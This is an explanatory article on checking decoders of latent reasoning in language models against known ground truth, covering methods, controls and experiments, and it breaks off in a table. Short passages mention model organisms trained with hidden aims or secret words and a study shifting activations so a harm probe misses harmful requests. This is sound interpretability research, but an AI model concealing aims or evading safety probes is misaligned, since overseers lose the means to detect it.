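# Validating decoded renderings of latent reasoning against known ground truth

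## What a decoder of latent reasoning does, and what its output can be checked against

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models work through a hard problem by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which anyone can read. Other intermediate work, called latent reasoning, takes place in vectors of numbers inside the network and never becomes text. A decoder is any procedure that turns these vectors into something a person can read. Its output, the rendering, may be a sentence, an equation, a game board, a plan or a picture. Validating a decoder means running it where the right answer is already known and comparing the rendering with that answer.

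Checking a decoder's output against known ground truth matters because several decoders are language models, which produce fluent prose whether or not it is right. The check is complicated because one short rendering can be read as several different claims about the model.

### Activations and latent tokens

A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text on a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer. At each layer and position, the network computes a vector called an activation, often thousands of numbers long. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions, and passes new activations up. At the top, the model multiplies the last activation (its final hidden state) by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The model emits one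 token, and the next position starts from that token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table, so any other information in the final hidden state is not part of the next position's input.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this step of choosing a word. Their method, Coconut, inserts a marker after the question that opens a latent mode. From there the model takes its final hidden state and uses it directly as the next input. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x and h for a final hidden state. If the opening marker sits at position i, the inputs run

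e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

until a closing marker returns the model to ordinary words. Each h in that sequence is a latent token. The number of latent tokens is normally a constant that the researchers set in advance.

Coconut learns from written solutions in stages. At stage k, the training procedure replaces the first k written steps of each solution with k × c latent tokens, where c is a chosen constant, and scores the model only on the remaining words. This objective rewards whatever helps predict the rest of the solution, and Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push a latent token to compress the step it replaced. Someone testing a decoder therefore can't assume that the second latent token contains the second step.

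*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop but inserts a small two-layer network between one latent token and the next, and it trains the model differently. The same model learns both as a teacher, which writes out the full solution, and as a student, which produces latent tokens and then the answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's error, the student's error and a distance between their activations. CODI measures that distance across all layers, but only at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). Shen and colleagues also drop the last written step from the teacher's solutions, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it and skip the reasoning. The loss does not pair each latent token with a written step, although a later summary in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) could suggest this by describing CODI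 as aligning hidden states at specific reasoning steps.

Ordinary models also reason to some extent in their activations, between one word and the next. Most of the decoders below work on either kind of model.

### The decoders

**Vocabulary projection** takes the least computation. It multiplies an activation by the model's own output matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top ten. The method suits latent tokens in Coconut because they are final hidden states, the kind of vector the output matrix normally receives. Hao and colleagues note that the model has no defined next word in latent mode, because the vector is not meant to be turned back into language, but the projection can still be computed. The method is less reliable at earlier layers because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, according to the documentation of *Tuned Lens*,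 a variant of the method. The tuned lens therefore trains a correction for each layer, with the model's final prediction as the target. Both versions produce a list of single tokens without grammar, so a number that the vocabulary splits into two tokens cannot appear whole.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to extract one chosen variable. To build a probe for the first intermediate result in a set of arithmetic problems, a researcher collects activations from many problems, labels each with the correct value, fits a linear map from activation to label, and tests it on problems left out of the fitting. The research group Bau Lab points out that, because the labels are chosen in advance, the probe's output may not reflect how the model itself works on its original task. The probe will also return a value for the first intermediate result when the activation contains none.

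**Step decoders** are trained together with the model. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second language model during training, which receives one latent token and must write out the matching step of the solution. The decoder's errors propagate back through the latent token into the main model, which learns to produce latent tokens that the decoder can render. The main model answers without the decoder once training ends, but a researcher can keep it for inspection. Because the two were trained together, a good score for the decoder gives no particular reason to expect success on a model trained without one.

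**Activation oracles** answer questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and give it a prompt with the number of a layer, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Near the bottom of the network the method adds a target activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder, rescaled to match:

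h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This preserves the direction of v but not its length. The oracle is trained on three kinds of examples. Some pair activations from a conversation with questions about the assistant's instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. Others turn existing classification datasets into yes/no questions. The rest train the oracle to predict between 1 and 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations, which needs no labelling and so scales to any corpus. The answers in all three kinds come from text or from labels on text. Karvonen and colleagues treat recovering information that is absent from the input as outside the training distribution, and they design their tests around it.

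A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of two language models trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer under study, estimates the original activation from the description alone.

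Training has two phases. The first is a warm start, needed because an untrained verbalizer has never received activations as input and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, reads snippets of text and summarises what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to map activations to these summaries, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since the NLA first learns to describe activations from another model's guesses. The second phase is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation, each description earns a reward equal to minus its reconstruction error, and the update makes the better ones more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer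 from drifting into unreadable text.

### What reconstruction measures

With h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstructor's estimate, the NLA loss is the mean squared error

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E is the average over activations and sampled descriptions. A raw error is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

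FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and returns the mean every time.

If the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Their mean is 0.14, so FVE = 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. Returning the mean both times would give an FVE of 0, perfect reconstruction would give 1, and anything worse than returning the mean would give a negative number.

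Suppose the verbalizer wrote "apple" for the first vector and "pear" for the second, although neither vector has anything to do with fruit. A reconstructor that had learned this code could return both vectors exactly, and FVE would be 1. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that accurate reconstruction shows the text is sufficient to identify the activation, but the text can still describe it wrongly. The warm start makes such a blatant code unlikely, but the loss doesn't rule it out. A likelier shortcut, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, is to repeat the input text word for word. This also satisfies the objective, but the reader learns nothing about what the model did with the text. FVE is therefore a measure of training progress, and each sentence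 in a description has to be checked separately because NLA text does contain false claims.

### Four claims in one rendering

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses a word problem that can serve as a running example. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend? The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Suppose a decoder renders a latent token from this problem as "the model is holding 30".

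A search of the question confirms that 30 does not appear in it, so the decoder cannot simply have copied the number from the input. In a problem about 30 crosswords, the rendering could be text inversion, the recovery of nearby input from the activation. Searching for the string is not enough, because anyone who reads Carmen's problem can work out 30. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether a verbalizer needs the target model's activations at all, or could answer from the input text alone. The fair comparison is therefore a second model that gets the question but no activations. A decoder that does no better than this baseline has not been shown to add anything.

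A stronger claim is that 30 can be recovered from the activation. Accuracy on held-out problems is evidence about this, provided the decoder could have failed. As a control for vocabulary projection, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also search the top ten tokens for the working of other, randomly chosen problems with the same number of steps. If that working appeared as often as the correct working, it would suggest that the lists could contain the working of almost any problem. Much of the discussion of "faithful" decoding concerns only this claim. For example, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a statement faithful when it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly excludes whether the statement describes the model's downstream computation.

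A decoder can output a conclusion that the model never computed, by inferring it from information in the activation. Anthropic's account of activation oracles gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but hasn't combined them into the belief that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on demographics might combine them itself. In the Carmen example, the activation might encode only 10 and 3, and a capable decoder might do the multiplication. A linear probe or a vocabulary projection is much less able to make such inferences, which is a good reason to use these simpler tools alongside more capable decoders.

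One way to test whether the model computed 30 is to change an operand. If a crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10, the rendering should change to 36. Dilgren and Wiegreffe check each candidate step with three altered prompts of this sort. This check detects a decoder that outputs 30 regardless of the prompt, but not one that does the multiplication itself, since that decoder would also output 36. To tell whether the decoder is reading the network's result or computing its own, a researcher could use a network with a known arithmetic fault, such as one that gets 28 for 10 × 3. A decoder that tracks the network should then output 28, while one that does the multiplication itself will output 30.

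Finally, the rendering might mean that the model uses 30 to reach its answer. Decoding alone can't settle this, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that finding the expected working in the latent tokens does not prove that the model relies on it. Testing this requires an intervention such as patching, in which a researcher replaces one activation with another and observes the output. If the model uses 30, putting the latent token from the 12-minute version into the original problem should change the answer from 70 to 76. A swapped vector carries more than one number, so a control is useful. A token from a version with 5 crosswords at 6 minutes each, where the product is still 30, should leave the answer at 70. If the first swap has no effect, the model may not use the number, or it may hold a second copy at another position.

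These readings can't be ordered so that each one implies the one before it, because a model can use a 30 that was given in the question rather than computed, and it can also compute a 30 that doesn't affect the answer.

### Where known answers come from

In general, nobody has a record of what an activation encodes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers have to create settings where they can know, or at least predict, what it encodes.

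The simplest check uses a task with known intermediate values. Arithmetic problems come with a gold trace, the correct sequence of steps, and a tester can compare a rendering with it step by step. This comparison gives good evidence on whether a value can be recovered, and repeating it with altered operands gives some evidence on whether the model computed that value. But the model may not have solved the problem the way the gold trace does. Many problems have several correct solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept between 1 and 10 gold traces for each. If the model takes a route that isn't on the list, a correct decoder will still appear to be wrong.

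If a researcher constructs a network so that its weights carry out a chosen algorithm, the researcher knows from the construction what each activation contains, including any deliberate fault. Comparing a decoder's output with that known content is the most direct way to check it against what the model computed. However, a network simple enough to specify in full may bear little resemblance to the ones people want to decode.

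An implanted trait provides a less precise check but allows a more natural model. Researchers train a model, called a model organism, to have a secret or a hidden aim, and then test whether the decoder finds it. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, test their oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word is nowhere in the prompt, so the decoder cannot get it by copying the input. However, the training determines what the model knows, not which activation carries it, so a decoder that misses the word at one position may still be correct about that position.

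The last source is a predicted effect of an edit, which can be tested without knowing the internal value beforehand. If a rendering is right about something the model uses, changing that content inside the model should change the output in a way researchers can write down in advance, as with Carmen's 76 minutes. With NLAs, a researcher can make the change directly by rewriting a phrase in the description, running both versions through the reconstructor, and adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The prediction has to be specific, because almost any large enough push to an activation will change the output somehow, and an unpredicted change is weak evidence of whether the rendering was right.

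## Synthetic tasks whose intermediate values are known

A tester can check a decoder of latent tokens against the gold trace of an arithmetic word problem, or against the chain of categories that leads from premise to conclusion in a logic puzzle. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran an extensive set of such tests in a sensible order. They checked whether the models needed their latent tokens at all, then searched those tokens for the gold trace, and finally tried to decode a trace without knowing the right one.

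They used two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion), each in a Coconut and a CODI version with six latent tokens. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8k-Aug, a set of school word problems whose solutions are short lists of equations. The logic problems came from PrOntoQA and ProsQA, which use made-up categories. In one ProsQA problem, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. The question mixes these three facts with dozens of others. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require planning, and it has more chains of facts that don't lead to the answer than PrOntoQA does.

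None of these models is good at arithmetic. The Coconut versions answered 33.1% (GPT-2) and 35.7% (Llama) of the GSM8k-Aug test problems correctly, and the CODI versions 42.2% and 56.0%. Most of the decoding figures below are percentages of the problems the model answered correctly, so a figure above 90% can represent less than a third of all the test problems.

### Checking that the model needs its latent tokens

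A perfect rendering of a latent token explains little if the model would give the same answer without that token. The simplest check is early stopping. Dilgren and Wiegreffe insert the closing marker early to force an answer after 0 to 5 latent tokens, then compare each forced answer with the answer after all six. The first match is the smallest number of latent tokens that gives the same answer as the full run. The stable match is the smallest number after which the answer stops changing. If the answers after 0 to 6 tokens are 50, 80, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70, the first match comes at 2 tokens and the stable match at 4, or 33% and 67% of the budget.

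On GSM8k-Aug, the average stable match came at 69% of the budget for Coconut on GPT-2, 54% for CODI on GPT-2, 38% for CODI on Llama and 23% for Coconut on Llama. On the two logic datasets, the average never exceeded 4%. Coconut on GPT-2 reached its final answer to every ProsQA question without any latent tokens. Models that write out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps on the same puzzles.

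Latent tokens could still carry useful information that rarely changes the answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each one with the average latent token for its position, which keeps what all problems have in common and removes what is specific to each. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut on GPT-2, 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI on Llama, but by only 5.8 for Coconut on Llama. This small drop and the early stable match suggest that Coconut on Llama does most of its arithmetic without its latent tokens and is therefore a poor subject for decoding.

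Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 that answers immediately scored 76.0%. If the latent tokens do nothing, the 22-point gap may come from training, because Coconut learns from written solutions that the immediate-answer model never sees. To separate the effect of training from that of the latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a control from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025). A single network learns to answer in three modes (immediately, after written steps, or after latent tokens), and a marker in the input selects the mode. The Coconut version on GPT-2 scored 94.2% on ProsQA both in latent mode and when it answered immediately, so training seems to account for the whole advantage.

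On arithmetic, the same control showed no consistent benefit from latent tokens. Coconut's latent mode scored 22.1% against 22.4% for immediate answers on GPT-2, and 30.1% against 29.2% on Llama. CODI gained 5.9 points from its latent tokens on GPT-2 but lost 2.4 on Llama, where Cywinski and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9. So a network that has also learned to answer directly can do about as well without latent tokens, even though most of the single-mode networks lose much of their accuracy without them. Because the need for latent tokens depends on the particular trained network, a tester has to check the same network that the decoder will read.

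Removing latent tokens can also mislead if the model starts writing out its reasoning instead. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a Coconut variant that kept returning to other stages of the training curriculum. When they removed its latent tokens, its arithmetic accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.1%. The model probably went back to writing out the steps, as in the earliest stage, since their ordinary chain-of-thought model scored a similar 41.9%. A removal test should therefore make the model give its final answer immediately.

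Another problem with PrOntoQA, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed, is that counting alone solves every puzzle. At each fork, the right branch is the category with the most categories below it, which is also the one the question mentions more often. In a puzzle about Max, who is both a vumpus and a lorpus, vumpus leads to two further categories and lorpus to one, so the right path goes through vumpus. A model could learn this rule instead of deducing the answer. If a decoder then produced a chain of deductions that matched the gold trace, the chain would still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

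Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in larger models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, they trained Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped latent tokens between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after, although 17.9% of its answers changed. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% and changed 52.8% of the answers.

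Zhang and colleagues also shifted the vectors so that a probe would no longer classify a harmful request as harmful, and checked whether the model then complied. On Llama 3 8B this worked in 50% of cases for written reasoning and 5% for latent tokens. On Qwen 2.5 7B the gap was much smaller, 11.9% against 9.6%. They conclude that latent tokens are placeholders, and *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly reports that latent tokens that stand for images have little effect on a model's output. But Zhang and colleagues taught their models latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found it unnecessary. Models trained on a task that requires latent tokens might behave differently.

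### The dispute over parallel search

ProsQA's failure on this check matters because the task supplied the main evidence for Hao and colleagues' proposal that one latent token can encode several possible next steps at once. A Coconut model could then run a breadth-first search, covering every category one step away, then every category two steps away, without committing to a path. Their evidence was vocabulary projection, which showed probability spread over several candidate categories after the first latent token and more concentrated after the second. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a theory in which the i-th latent token is the average of the embeddings of everything reachable in i steps. They also trained a two-layer model from scratch, and its latent tokens fitted the theory.

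Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked which category ranked highest in these projections, which Hao and colleagues had not reported, and found that it was the model's final answer. On their account, the model had its answer from the start, and the growing probability of that answer looked like a search narrowing down.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same view about pretrained models but a different one about models trained from scratch. They trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and three other pretrained models on ProsQA, and removing the latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point. They then sorted the categories in each projection into the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final target and everything else. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, the correct next step ranked highest until the final target passed it at the end.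 In the Coconut version, the target ranked highest from the beginning.

Their small models trained from scratch did need latent tokens. A two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them, and its latent tokens gave most probability to the correct next step and some to the wrong neighbours, as expected from parallel search. Part of this pattern comes from the training objective, which scored the model on predicting the i-th node of the path from i latent tokens. How much a model needs latent tokens also depends on its shape. With the size fixed at about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model fell from 96.0% to 30.9% without them, but a narrow twelve-layer model only fell from 72.4% to 70.0%.

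Aswal and colleagues tested whether the search pattern needs a latent loop. They trained a model on Coconut's curriculum but replaced the latent tokens with learned filler tokens. The model still showed rising probability on the correct branch and a narrowing spread. Their variant with the mixed-up curriculum, which has the loop, showed the reverse. The pattern seems to come from the curriculum more than from the loop.

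The parallel-search claim looks wrong about what the latent tokens contribute in pretrained models, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open that some search happens while the model processes the question. The claim still has decent support for small models trained from scratch. A decoder that rendered a ProsQA latent token as "comparing three branches" could therefore be right about one of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' from-scratch models and wrong about their fine-tuned GPT-2, on much the same puzzle.

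Tasks with a fixed order of steps give a clearer picture of what latent tokens do contain. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of multiplication in which each result feeds the next. The rule is s₁ = x₁ and then

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Vocabulary projection found s₂ in all six latent tokens, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

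Liang and Pan then used patching to test where s₂ affects the answer. They ran the model with a wrong second input and pasted in activations from the correct run. This restored every answer at the opening marker (at the best layer), about 80% at the first latent token, about 70% at the second, and none at later tokens. In another test, they let the answer position attend to only one of these positions at a time, and any one of the first four latent tokens was enough to recover most of the accuracy. In the fifth and sixth latent tokens, then, s₂ is easy to read but has no detected effect on the answer. A decoder that finds s₂ there is correct about the content, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model uses s₂ from those tokens to calculate the answer.

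All the intermediate values were decodable in chains of two or three multiplications, but usually only the last one or two were in chains of four or more. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information a model can discard without changing the answer. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 sends both 3 and 8 to 30, so which one came before no longer affects the result. Modulo a prime such as 53, multiplying by any number except 0 loses nothing, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. With prime moduli, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became faint or disappeared. When a decoder fails to find s₂ in a long chain, the value may therefore be absent from the model.

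Cywinski and colleagues found that a CODI model solving three-step word problems regularly stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six latent tokens. Patching confirmed that the model needed these values, which is better evidence than most work in this area has.

### Searching for the gold trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded only GSM8k-Aug because the logic datasets failed the first check. They wrote a backtracking search to judge thousands of vocabulary projections without reading each one. The search starts from the last step of the gold trace and checks that the answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the answer position. It then moves backwards through the latent positions, looking for the numbers used in that step, then the numbers used to produce those, and so on. Every number must appear earlier than the result it helps to produce. The trace counts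 as found if the search locates all its numbers.

Carmen's problem (3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each) shows the search at work on Coconut with GPT-2. There are seven vectors to project, because the opening marker also outputs one. Numbering them from 0, the search does the following:

- It finds 70 at the answer position. The last step was 30 + 40, so it now needs a 30 and a 40.
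- It finds 40 at the top of the list for vector 4, and now needs a 5 and an 8. Both are in the list for vector 3.
- It finds 30 at the top of the list for vector 1, and now needs a 10 and a 3. Both are in the list for vector 0.

A 30 also appears in second place at vector 5. The search records such alternatives and selects the one with the higher rank and earlier position. It ignores plus and times signs, which these models rarely encode in a form that vocabulary projection can detect.

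For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems. The share rose to 65% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search take operands from the question. Taking operands from the question makes a large difference for the other three models, whose latent tokens tend to contain results but not the operands that produced them.

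| What the search looked for | Operands only from latent tokens | Operands also from the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any gold trace, Coconut on GPT-2, correct answers | 65% | 93% |
| Any gold trace, other three models, correct answers | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| Any gold trace, all four models, wrong answers | | 24–36% |
| Best of five random traces, all four models | | 2–8% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. The search can choose from up to 70 tokens in seven lists of ten, many of them small numbers, and from more in the question, so it could find some traces by chance. If the five traces borrowed from other problems had turned up 85% of the time, the 93% would be very weak evidence about the model. They turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of the 93%.

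Letting the search use numbers from the question favours the gold trace, because the gold trace needs exactly the operands in Carmen's question, while a random trace mostly needs others. The margin in the right-hand column is therefore probably somewhat too large. A harder baseline would use wrong working from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for Carmen.

A search for a known trace can succeed even when the model answers wrongly. In one problem, Bailey receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends with 100 dollars, and the question is how much she had at the start. The gold trace is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, apparently by adding the 40, but the search still found the gold trace because 60 was among the ten tokens at the answer position. The correct working was present and the wrong working scored higher, but the search can't tell them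 apart. A good decoder would render this model's reasoning as 100 + 40.

The search also misses traces that are probably there. In a problem about crabs, the model seems to have added three numbers in one step, where the gold trace uses two steps. In a problem about watermelons, it encoded 30% as "30", where the gold trace has 30/100. In a third problem, the search was for 21, but the list had only 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

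Longer problems are harder to decode. For Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85% to 20%. Some fall is inevitable because decoding succeeds only if every step is found. But if CODI's 85% came from two steps that each had a 92% chance of being found, five such steps would give about 66%, so the extra steps alone don't seem to explain the drop to 20%. The larger drop would fit Liang and Pan's observation that early values drop out in longer chains.

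Aswal and colleagues' filler-token model, which has no latent loop, had a higher overall rate of decoded gold values than CODI but much lower arithmetic accuracy (26.4% against 41.8%). The rendering may be correct in both cases, but finding intermediate results doesn't show that the latent loop produced them, or that a model with more of them reasons better.

### Decoding without a gold trace

In practice, nobody has a gold trace for the reasoning they want to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore wrote a second procedure, forward chaining, which proposes steps and tests them. For each latent token, it assumes the highest-ranked whole number is the result of a step. It then lists every sum, difference, product or quotient of two or three available numbers that gives this result. The available numbers come from the question, earlier results and the list at a previous position.

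The procedure then applies the changed-operand check to each candidate on up to three versions of the question. A candidate passes if the top number at that latent token changes as the candidate predicts. Finally, the procedure works back from the answer to link the steps.

One of the problems has Ali with 22 medals and his friend Izzy with 5 fewer, and the total number given out is 10 times what they have together. In CODI on Llama, the top number at one latent token is 17. Two candidates fit, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10:

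| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | (not involved) | 7 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | (not tried) | 16 |

The true step passes all three of its tests, and the false one passes only one. The next step, 22 + 17 = 39, also passes all three, and the last, 39 × 10 = 390, passes two. The whole trace is verified if each step must pass at least one or two tests, but not if each must pass all three.

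Coconut on GPT-2 had a verified trace for 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests and 67% with three. The 93% figure is the least informative, because 5 + 22 − 10 would also have counted as verified with one test if the procedure had reached it first. Coconut's figures were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, whereas CODI's differed by at most 8.

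The procedure works only on problems where every number is a single token and no two numbers are equal, because otherwise it would be unclear which one to change. That left 460 of the 1,194 problems with a usable gold trace. The procedure doesn't suit puzzles whose steps can only be "true" or "false", since many steps would share the same result.

Verified traces were much less common for wrong answers, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it answers incorrectly, and that a missing trace could be a warning sign. The test may account for some of the gap because it assumes correct arithmetic, so a model that follows the right steps but miscalculates one of them will also fail the test.

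Even when a trace passes all three tests, Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses it. Changing 22 to 23 in the question changes the number at the latent token from 17 to 18 and the answer from 390 to 410, but the question could affect each separately. Only an intervention on the latent token itself, like the patching by Cywinski and colleagues and by Liang and Pan, can show whether the answer depends on that number. In Liang and Pan's model, s₂ would presumably have passed a changed-question test at the sixth latent token, yet they found no sign that the answer depends on s₂ there.

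### Decoders trained on gold steps

Vocabulary projection can't do arithmetic, so when it shows a 30 in Carmen's problem, the 30 came from the model. This is less clear for a decoder that has learned from gold traces. One example is the SIM-CoT decoder of Wei and colleagues. With zₖ for the k-th latent token and yₖ,ₜ for the t-th word of the k-th gold step, its loss is

L = − Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

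Training with SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, but raised CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%. Wei and colleagues also found that ordinary Coconut training could collapse to 12.5% accuracy with five latent tokens, and SIM-CoT prevented this.

In the formula, each word depends on the latent token and on the words before it, so the decoder could also supply part of a step from its own knowledge. Once the decoder has written "10 × 3 =", any competent language model will continue with 30, whatever the latent token contains. The latent token therefore needs to encode only 10, 3 and the multiplication. During training the earlier words are always correct, which makes the result even easier to predict. A tester could reduce this problem by training the decoder to write the result first.

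The risk is greater if the decoder also receives the question. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to rebuild a full reasoning trace from the question, the latent tokens and the final answer. The stated rationale is that this forces the latent tokens to be sufficient, but it only forces the three inputs to be sufficient together. A good language model given Carmen's question and the answer 70 could write out the whole trace without any latent tokens.

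A shuffled-activation control would expose this. The tester keeps the question and answer in place, swaps in latent tokens from an unrelated problem, and scores the decoder against the original gold trace. If the score falls from 90% to 85%, the latent tokens contributed about five points. For SIM-CoT's decoder, which receives only the latent token, the same control measures how often it gets a step right just by writing common steps.

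Shuffling won't detect a decoder that does the multiplication itself, because the operands move with the latent token. To detect one, the tester can use the model's own mistakes instead of introducing a fault deliberately. For Bailey's problem, a decoder that tends to write correct steps would give 100 − 40 = 60, while one that follows the model would give 100 + 40 = 140. Holding out whole types of solution, not just individual problems, would also help. If every training problem with two products ends by adding them, the tester can try problems that end by subtracting and see whether the decoder still writes a sum.

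A linear map is much less capable than a language model, but it also needs controls. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) averaged the latent tokens that roughly correspond to each written step, then trained a linear map to turn this average into the activation at the end of the same step in a written solution. They scored the map by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It scored 0.61 higher than the unchanged latent average. They describe the latent tokens as faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

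That comparison is too easy because activations from one model often share a large common component, and a map can score well by reproducing it. Suppose the activations for two different steps are (10, 1) and (10, −1). A map that always returns (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with both but does not distinguish the steps. Better baselines are the average step activation and a map trained on shuffled pairs. Chang and colleagues also projected the latent averages into the vocabulary, and the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. That match rate is harder to get from a common component alone, unless a few tokens appear in most steps.

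Their own removal test is another reason for caution. Removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of the answers, so even if the map does recover the steps, the model usually gives the same answer without them.

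## Models built to run a known algorithm

A trained model may not follow the gold trace, so a researcher can instead write the algorithm first and then construct a network that runs it. The researcher then knows what the activations at each layer contain and what they don't contain yet.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) published *Tracr*, the compiler that later test beds build on. It takes a program written in RASP and outputs the weights of a transformer that runs the program. RASP is a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute.

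A RASP variable has one value for each token position. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from values at the same position, roughly like a transformer's MLP layers, the feed-forward networks that alternate with attention. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, roughly like attention. The operation uses a yes/no rule to select which positions to read, then averages their values.

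Tracr first turns the program into a graph of dependencies and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates every elementwise operation into an MLP and every select-aggregate operation into an attention head, and places them in layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on. Each variable has activation dimensions reserved for it at every layer. A categorical variable takes one dimension per possible value, and a numerical variable takes a single dimension.

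The standard example computes the running fraction of "x" tokens:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the indicator is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the indicator over them. The output is 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Its architecture always starts with attention and ends with an MLP, so two of its four layers do nothing.

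| After this layer | is_x | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input embedding | empty | empty |
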